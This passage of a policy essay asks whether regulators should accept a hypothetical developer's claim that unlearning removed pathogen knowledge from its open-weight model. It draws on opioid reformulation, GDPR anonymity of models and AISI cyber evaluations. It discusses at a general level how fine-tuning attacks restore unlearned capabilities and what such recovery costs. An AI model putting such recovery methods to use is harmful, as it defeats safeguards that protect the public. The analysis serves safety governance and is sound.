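Another is that some people switched drugs. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose more after the change in American states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, estimated that the extra heroin deaths cancelled out the opioid deaths that the new tablet prevented. The heroin supply was also changing in those years, and comparing states can only partly separate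 its effect from the new tablet's. Even so, total deaths may not have fallen, although the tablet did roughly what the laboratory tests predicted.

FDA's guidance asks companies to anticipate such shifts between ways of taking a drug, for instance from snorting to injecting, which spreads infections. Shifts between products matter for AI too. If Larkfield-2's unlearning withstood every attack, someone who wanted help with a pathogen might download a different model. The unlearning would then have prevented little harm, although publishing Larkfield-2 would not have added much either.

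### AI models that may contain personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer that trained a model on personal data gains a great deal if the finished model counts as anonymous. In July 2024, the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, took the view that large language models store no personal data (Hamburg DPA, 2024). That view would have made every such model anonymous without any testing.

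Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected any such general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into the training, the likelihood of getting that data out is "insignificant", both through extraction from the model itself and through ordinary queries. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including the cost, the time and the available technology.

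The test covers every person, so a low average risk is not enough to pass it. Suppose a developer trained a model on the records of ten million people, and an attacker could extract the records of one person in a million. The average risk would be tiny, but the attacker could still expose ten people, so the model would not be anonymous. The average scores for TAR, the tamper-resistance method, could hide failures in the same way.

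National authorities judge a developer's claim that a model is anonymous, starting from the developer's documents. These should cover the data sources, filtering, training methods and attackers the developer considered, as well as who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only, and that "a mere assertion of anonymity" does not exempt a model from the GDPR. If an authority can't confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

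Publishing a model makes the claim harder to prove. The Board says an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. It also notes that measures that stop a model from revealing data in its answers may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) to consider attackers from the weakest to the strongest and to try attacks in order of difficulty. If an attack succeeds, the developer may stop and accept that the GDPR applies. If none does, the developer still can't assume that the model would resist another technique. The CNIL adds that contracts restricting a model's use can supplement technical measures but don't replace them.

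Data that was once anonymous can also become identifiable. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, cover anonymous data in general. According to *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, they advise reassessing anonymity periodically because techniques for identifying people keep improving. If personal data turns out to be recoverable from a model, the GDPR applies to it. An authority that finds a breach can fine the developer or order it to delete the training data, or even the model where that is proportionate.

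The leading recent judgment on anonymity concerns a dataset, not an AI model. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the Board had not told people about this. On 4 September 2025 (IDPC, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026), the Court of Justice set aside a lower court's ruling in the Board's favour and sent the case back. But it also held that the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026).

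This approach helps a company that gives data to one recipient under strict conditions. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the question is who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. Anyone might hold a published model, including someone with the skill and extra information to extract what is left.

The authorities have little experience of enforcing these rules against AI developers. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The law may also change, because the European Commission has proposed a new definition of personal data based on the 2025 judgment. National Law Review (2026) reports that the EDPB was markedly uneasy about the proposal.

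The Board's test is about getting data out of a model, but Larkfield also has to worry about people putting knowledge back in. Someone who already has a patient's record gains nothing by training a model on it, but someone who has a set of papers on pathogens may gain a lot, because the model can then explain the papers and help apply them.

### What carries over to open weights

Strains and tablets are physical objects, so authorities and companies can trace many of them and stop supplying more. In 2017 the FDA asked the drug company Endo to withdraw another reformulated opioid, Opana ER, after people who used to snort it began injecting it. Endo stopped selling it, and people used up whatever tablets they still had. Copies of Larkfield-2 would not run out, and anyone who had one could make any number of others.

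The error rate an authority should accept depends on whether it can reverse a mistaken approval. Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken approval does $10 million of harm a month. If the authority can correct it after six months, the mistake costs $60 million. If it can't, and the model remains useful to attackers for five years, the mistake costs $600 million. An authority willing to accept a 5 percent chance of error in the first case should accept only 0.5 percent in the second. A standard of evidence that works for vaccine strains may therefore be too low for open weights.

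The ability to restore a strain or tamper with a tablet also spreads less easily than a restored model. The Junín study is public, but a reader would still need the virus, a suitable laboratory and years of training to use it. Instructions for tampering with a tablet can circulate online, but each user has to repeat the work on every tablet. With a model, only the first attacker has to do the work, because others can download the restored version. If restoring Larkfield-2's capability costs $50,000 and a thousand people download the result, the cost averages $50 per person.

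The rule that a restored strain is regulated again would therefore be much weaker for AI. A government could apply its rules for dangerous models to any restored version of Larkfield-2. Hospitals and companies would mostly obey, and hosting sites could take copies down, but the rules probably wouldn't deter an anonymous person who shares the file privately.

Much of the procedure would still work, because it comes before release. Larkfield would have to apply, and the authority would decide on a named version of the model, publish the outcome and hear appeals. If Larkfield's evidence was incomplete, the authority would refuse or wait, as the select agent programme does. It could also ask, as the programme does, how hard it would be to engineer the danger back. The FDA and the EDPB ask similar questions about effort and cost, and neither requires a guarantee that nobody will succeed.

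FDA's approach to laboratory testing would improve Larkfield's application the most. The company's engineers stopped after two weeks of failed attacks. Under FDA's approach, they would have tried stronger attacks until one worked, then reported what it took. The authority could then judge how hard recovery was with that attack, although an easier method might still exist.

Studies after release are also worth requiring, but they can't do as much for open weights as they do for medicines, because the authority can't change copies that have already been published. If researchers found an inexpensive way to restore Larkfield-2's capability, the authority could withdraw its acceptance of the claim, along with any exemption or purchasing advantage Larkfield had gained from it. It could also refuse the next developer that relied on the same method.

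## The policy options and the arguments over them

The authority needs a general rule before it answers Larkfield, because the next developer will ask for the same treatment. It could ignore removal claims, treat a verified claim as sufficient for release, or consider the claim as one factor in a wider risk assessment. It could also leave its release policy unchanged and reward verified claims with public money. Each option relies on different parts of Larkfield's argument.

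| Option | What a successful claim earns | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore removal claims | Nothing | None of the five premises |
| Treat a verified claim as sufficient | Permission to publish | All five premises |
| Count it in a wider assessment | A lower estimate of the model's risk | The benefits outweigh the remaining risk; the other four premises count as far as the evidence supports them |
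| Reward it outside licensing | Money, or preference in public purchasing | Tests can show a high recovery cost, and an outsider can confirm it |

### The case for each option

The strongest argument for ignoring removal claims is that the authority may not need them. Suppose it gives a team of attackers $200,000 and three months to alter Larkfield-2, then measures how much the altered model helps a novice. If the unlearning worked, the model will give little help and pass; otherwise it will fail. The authority never has to decide whether Larkfield "removed" anything, and developers still benefit from effective unlearning.

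This approach loses some information about how a model would withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. A model that never learned the material may resist future attacks better than one that suppresses it, but both could get the same score today. The testing also costs about as much as verifying a claim would. An authority that couldn't afford it might judge each model by what it could do before unlearning. That would be cheap and safe, but it would block models whose developers had removed the dangerous capability.

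Treating a verified claim as sufficient would make decisions predictable. Larkfield would know what it had to prove, and officials would have little room to favour one company over another. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in 2024 came close to this. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities. Otherwise it had to take precautions that a developer of open weights probably couldn't take. Certification was therefore the practical route to an open release, although the developer would have certified its own model.

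A rule like this depends on all five premises, and for the last one the legislature has to decide in advance that any model that passes is worth releasing. A verified claim could also be sufficient only for the capability it covers, so Larkfield, for example, would need separate evidence about hacking. Because outsiders have undone the leading unlearning methods so easily, an honest verifier would reject nearly every unlearned model today.

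If unlearning is one factor in a wider assessment, the authority can give partial weight to partial evidence. Suppose 200 groups would misuse Larkfield-2 if they could, and the cost of reversing the unlearning would stop 120 of them. Unlearning then seems to cut the number of dangerous users by 60 percent. But if there is an even chance that one of the other 80 groups publishes its restored copy for all to use, the expected number of groups kept out falls to 60, a reduction of 30 percent. The authority can still count this smaller reduction when it weighs the risks of release against the benefits.

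The weakness of this option is that officials can give the claim whatever weight produces the answer they want. One remedy is to make the authority state what it would have decided without the claim. If it would have refused release, then release depends on the claim, as it would under a rule that made the claim sufficient, so the claim needs equally good evidence.

A government can offer rewards even if it has no power over releases. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the American government sets criteria for performance and safety and promises to pay any American developer whose open-weight model meets them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars, because investors are wary of companies that give their models away. Hedlin also wants some agencies to prefer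 secure American open-weight models when they buy, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.

A government could adapt this scheme to removal claims by holding back part of the money. Suppose it offers $100 million, half on delivery and half if nobody has cheaply restored the capability after two years of public attack. A developer that thinks its model has an 80 percent chance of surviving would expect $90 million on average, and one that thinks the chance is 20 percent would expect $60 million. The second developer would still expect a large reward, so the government should probably hold back most of the money. A reward also can't stop a company from publishing a model that failed the test, and it may fund a dangerous model that nobody would otherwise have built.

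### Where companies and commentators stand

The public argument intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the leading American ones. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Reflection published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". They also ask the government to invest in computing, datasets and evaluation tools. Their position fits best with rewards outside licensing, since they don't want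 a licensing requirement that a removal claim could satisfy.

Google and OpenAI signed too, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), which calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In a statement for Anthropic that month, Amodei rejected a ban and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said that whether the risk of open models can be mitigated "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also mentioned possible ways to make open models safer, including research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio. On this view, Larkfield's unlearning would matter if it changed the test results.

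MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further than Amodei. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes that the government ban models that fail their assessments and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. MacCarthy thinks developers who publish a model's weights should still have to reduce its risks.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on "demonstrated safety", so that a model too risky to publish might still be available under restrictions. Under this proposal, developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows they can effectively mitigate its risks. The proposal is the clearest example of the wider assessment. It also gives Larkfield an alternative if its claim falls short, such as supervised access for hospitals and universities.

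### If comparable models are already public

According to the marginal-risk argument, refusing Larkfield achieves little if attackers can already download something equally dangerous. The benefit of refusing depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones.

The estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI ran 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts per model at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these tests as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI had found a gap of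 six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

Later estimates differ by subject and method. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in that area. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is smaller. It reports that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These comparisons use released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

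None of these figures is about biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. So Larkfield couldn't use these figures to show that its model adds little biological risk. To show that, it would have to compare Larkfield-2, after the best attack anyone can mount, with the most dangerous open model after a similar attack.

Suppose a government found that other open models would catch up with Larkfield-2 in six months. If copies with the unlearned capabilities restored would cause $10 million of expected harm a month, refusing to allow its release would prevent about $60 million of harm. That would be true even if people went on using the model for five years, because attackers would have an equally good alternative after six months.

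The six-month gap may be more useful if defenders take advantage of it. AISI describes it as time for people with access to the best closed models to prepare by fixing weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Preparation takes longer in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Six months would then be enough for only a small part of the work.

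The marginal-risk argument can also become circular. If Larkfield and a domestic rival both want to publish equally dangerous models, each can argue that refusing it is pointless because the other will publish anyway. If the authority accepts both arguments, its own approvals make them true. It should count only models that are already public or whose release it has no power to stop.

Small increases can also add up, as OpenAI warned when it released gpt-oss. A modest rise in a score can accompany an important change, as it did with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on a test of building software exploits, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 of the attack on average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of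 ten attempts. The four publicly released models that had completed it in earlier tests were all closed. An authority that looked only at the eight-point difference could have missed that an open model could now sometimes complete the attack, although the network had no active defenders and the best closed models still did much better.

A fixed baseline would deal with the accumulation. The authority could compare every new model with those that were public on a set date, and refuse any that exceeded that level by more than a stated amount. Larkfield could fairly complain that this holds it responsible for increases that other companies made, and refusing its model wouldn't undo those releases. The baseline is most useful as an alarm. When a model crosses it, the authority should stop relying on comparisons and examine the absolute risk.

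If the marginal-risk argument succeeds, Larkfield no longer needs its removal claim, because releasing the model adds little harm when an equally dangerous one is already public, whether or not the unlearning works. The claim matters only when the model would otherwise add substantial risk, and then the evidence for removal has to be good.

### What developers would do under each rule

If removal claims never count, Larkfield might stop paying for filtering and unlearning. MacCarthy argues that developers should still build in safeguards in general, even though someone may later strip them out. He notes that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning, or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs.

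MacCarthy is right that weak safeguards have some value. A model that refuses to explain nerve agents may deter an impulsive teenager who wouldn't know how to fine-tune it. That is a reason to require safeguards, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without them.

The worry about incentives also depends on how the authority judges models if it doesn't accept unlearning claims. If it attacks the model and judges the result, developers still benefit from making the removed material hard to recover. The incentive to unlearn disappears only if the authority judges the model as it was before unlearning. Even then, developers could benefit from filtering the training data, because a model trained on filtered data from the start has no earlier version that had learned the material.

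A rule that accepts claims too easily would do more damage. Suppose Larkfield searches thoroughly for ways to recover the removed capability and reports that recovery costs $50,000, while a competitor searches briefly and reports that it found no way to do it. If officials compare only the reports, they will favor the competitor, and Larkfield's engineers will learn to stop searching. The authority can prevent this by counting only the recovery cost that an outside tester measures, using a budget the authority sets.

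### Releases from other countries

A national rule binds only developers within the country's jurisdiction. Within days of the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two closed models in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and, as Lawfare recounts, promised customers borderless access. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The timing shows how quickly customers could find an alternative, though it doesn't show that the order caused these releases, since training a leading model takes months.

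Just Security objects to export controls on open models for similar reasons. Developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and the controls would probably hold back American innovation and do little to reduce foreign risks.

MacCarthy replies that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which many governments enforce to useful effect even though some criminals still get guns. Khawam thinks export controls can also work if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

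The comparison with guns is less reassuring for biological weapons. A gun law that keeps 95 percent of would-be offenders from getting a weapon saves many lives, but if a model ban stops 95 percent of groups that want to start a pandemic, the remaining 5 percent could still cause most of the harm. Amodei objects on related grounds to banning Chinese models in American businesses, since people planning such attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate ones.

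The effect of one country refusing a release therefore depends on what foreign developers have already published. By Raschka's measure, the United States would have withheld little general capability from the public by blocking Amazon Ergo, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. Blocking an American open model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, would have withheld capability that no open model could match.

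Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that effective control needs China's cooperation. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. MacCarthy would require all models sold in the American market, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules, to give the United States something to bargain with. Hedlin argues that the United States should have leading open models of its own before it proposes shared standards, because otherwise China may see the proposal as an attempt to damage Chinese industry.

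### Defenders and researchers

The signatories of the open letter say that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Many independent teams can also find and fix more weaknesses than one company. The lower cost of open-weight models strengthens their case. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital's security team might be able to afford hundreds of attempts with the cheapest model. AISI also says that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights.

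Attackers get the same prices, and Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, objects that equal access isn't enough. An attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to test and install repairs on every machine, so defenders need a better model before attackers get it. Releasing weights some months after trusted defenders have used the closed version would give them that advantage, but it would reduce the benefit to small organisations without early access.

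If a developer has removed a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, it can't also cite the benefit to defenders as a reason for release, because defenders can't use the model for that work. Removal and defensive use are easier to combine in biology, where a developer can publish the unlearned model and offer vaccine laboratories an unrestricted version on its own servers. Those laboratories would rely on a closed service, but the rest of the public would still get the open model.

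### Who gains from strict rules

Closed-model companies profit when competitors find it harder to publish models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to protect themselves. OpenAI was named in that 22 July headline but had signed the letter defending open weights by 27 July. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic in its full headline of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good.

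The open letter adds a safety argument. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one affects everyone, and outsiders may be unable to detect it. This danger is real, and governments have to count it as a drawback of refusal.

Amodei answers that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal, and that testing should exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. His company would still benefit from strict rules. Nvidia, on the other side, sells chips to people who run open models. These interests don't show whether fine-tuning can restore Larkfield-2's capability, which is one more reason for the authority to have an independent tester measure it.

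A verification rule can still unintentionally favour large companies. A $1.5 million examination costs 0.3 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 15 percent for one that earns $10 million. The government could pay for small developers' tests or charge in proportion to revenue. It shouldn't lower the standard for small developers, because the harm an attacker can do with a model doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it.

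### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the amendment limits how far the government can restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised the government that it might have to tailor its policies to those limits. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may tell people.

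Much of the dispute goes back to a lawsuit that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein brought in the 1990s over a rule requiring a licence to export encryption software. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that a district court accepted his claim that source code, which programmers write and read, was a form of speech. The appeals court declined to extend that ruling to object code, the version that only machines read, and the case never became binding precedent.

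Model weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that they work mainly as instructions for machines. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 adds that no human writes them and hardly anyone can interpret them, so they don't carry a message from one person to another. Its co-authors disagree about whether the bill was good policy but agree that the free-speech objection to it is weak.

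They do think a state could go too far, for example by rejecting safety certifications without reading them or deliberately setting a standard nobody could meet. A strict test that current models fail would be lawful in their view, even if developers had to wait for better safety methods. So an authority that refuses Larkfield should be able to show that its standard is based on the danger and would allow release if the danger were gone.

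Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, also expect a licensing system to survive even if courts give weights some protection. They consider administrative law a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new statute and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers protected expression.

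Courts haven't settled the question, so Vagle's advice to include free-speech protections in any licensing system is sensible. For Larkfield, that would mean published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and the right to appeal to a court. These protections would also improve decisions that have nothing to do with speech. Rewards raise fewer constitutional problems, because a company that doesn't get one can still publish.

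### Conditions for accepting a claim in part

An authority could give Larkfield's claim some weight and attach conditions to it. Several possible conditions come from the rules for weakened pathogens, opioids and anonymous data, and all of them have drawbacks.

The claim should name the capability, the version of the model and the lowest cost of recovering the capability that Larkfield is prepared to defend. Experts would have to write confidential lists of what the model should and shouldn't be able to do. The public WMDP questions cost more than $200,000, so a list for one field might cost about as much, and the authority would have to keep it secret.

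An expiry date would stop developers from relying on old evidence. If *C* is the recovery cost today, *M* is the lowest cost the authority will tolerate, and the cost halves every *h* years, the claim stays good for

*T* = *h* × log₂(*C* / *M*)

years. With *C* at $400,000, *M* at $100,000 and *h* at one year, that is two years. After two years Larkfield could lose its purchasing preference or exemption unless it supplied new evidence. Hospitals that had built their systems around the model would bear part of the cost, because they might have to replace it or pay for a new assessment.

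The expiry date would not affect weights already published, so before release the authority has to judge whether the claim will hold for as long as the model could add to the danger. If that is five years and the recovery cost halves each year, the cost would have to be $3.2 million today to still be $100,000 at the end. If equally dangerous models will be public within a year, $200,000 would be enough. The required cost therefore depends heavily on a forecast of what other developers will publish, and the authority should make that forecast itself.

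Retesting models against new recovery methods would show when an unlearning claim had failed. If a thorough retest costs $500,000 and the authority has accepted claims for 20 models, retesting all of them once a year would cost $10 million. Developers could cover this through a fee. Retesting can also help attackers. When the authority withdraws its acceptance of a claim, it reveals that a practical recovery method exists, even if it keeps the method secret. Keeping the withdrawal secret too would leave hospitals and other governments relying on a claim that the authority knows is false.

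Finally, Larkfield should be liable for false statements. Suppose early release is worth $20 million to the company, and a false claim has a 30 percent chance of being caught before release. Lying then pays unless the penalty exceeds

$20 million × 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ $47 million

If the chance of detection were 90 percent, a penalty of about $2.2 million would be enough. Better testing can therefore replace very large fines, which small developers couldn't pay.

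Liability for honest mistakes is harder to set. If Larkfield had to pay for all the harm that followed an unforeseeable attack, it might stop making removal claims or stop publishing, and it still couldn't pay for a pandemic. If it were liable only for what it knew, it would have a reason not to run tests that might undermine its claims. A compromise would be to make Larkfield liable for hiding results and for skipping tests the authority specified. The public would then bear the losses from attacks that those tests missed.
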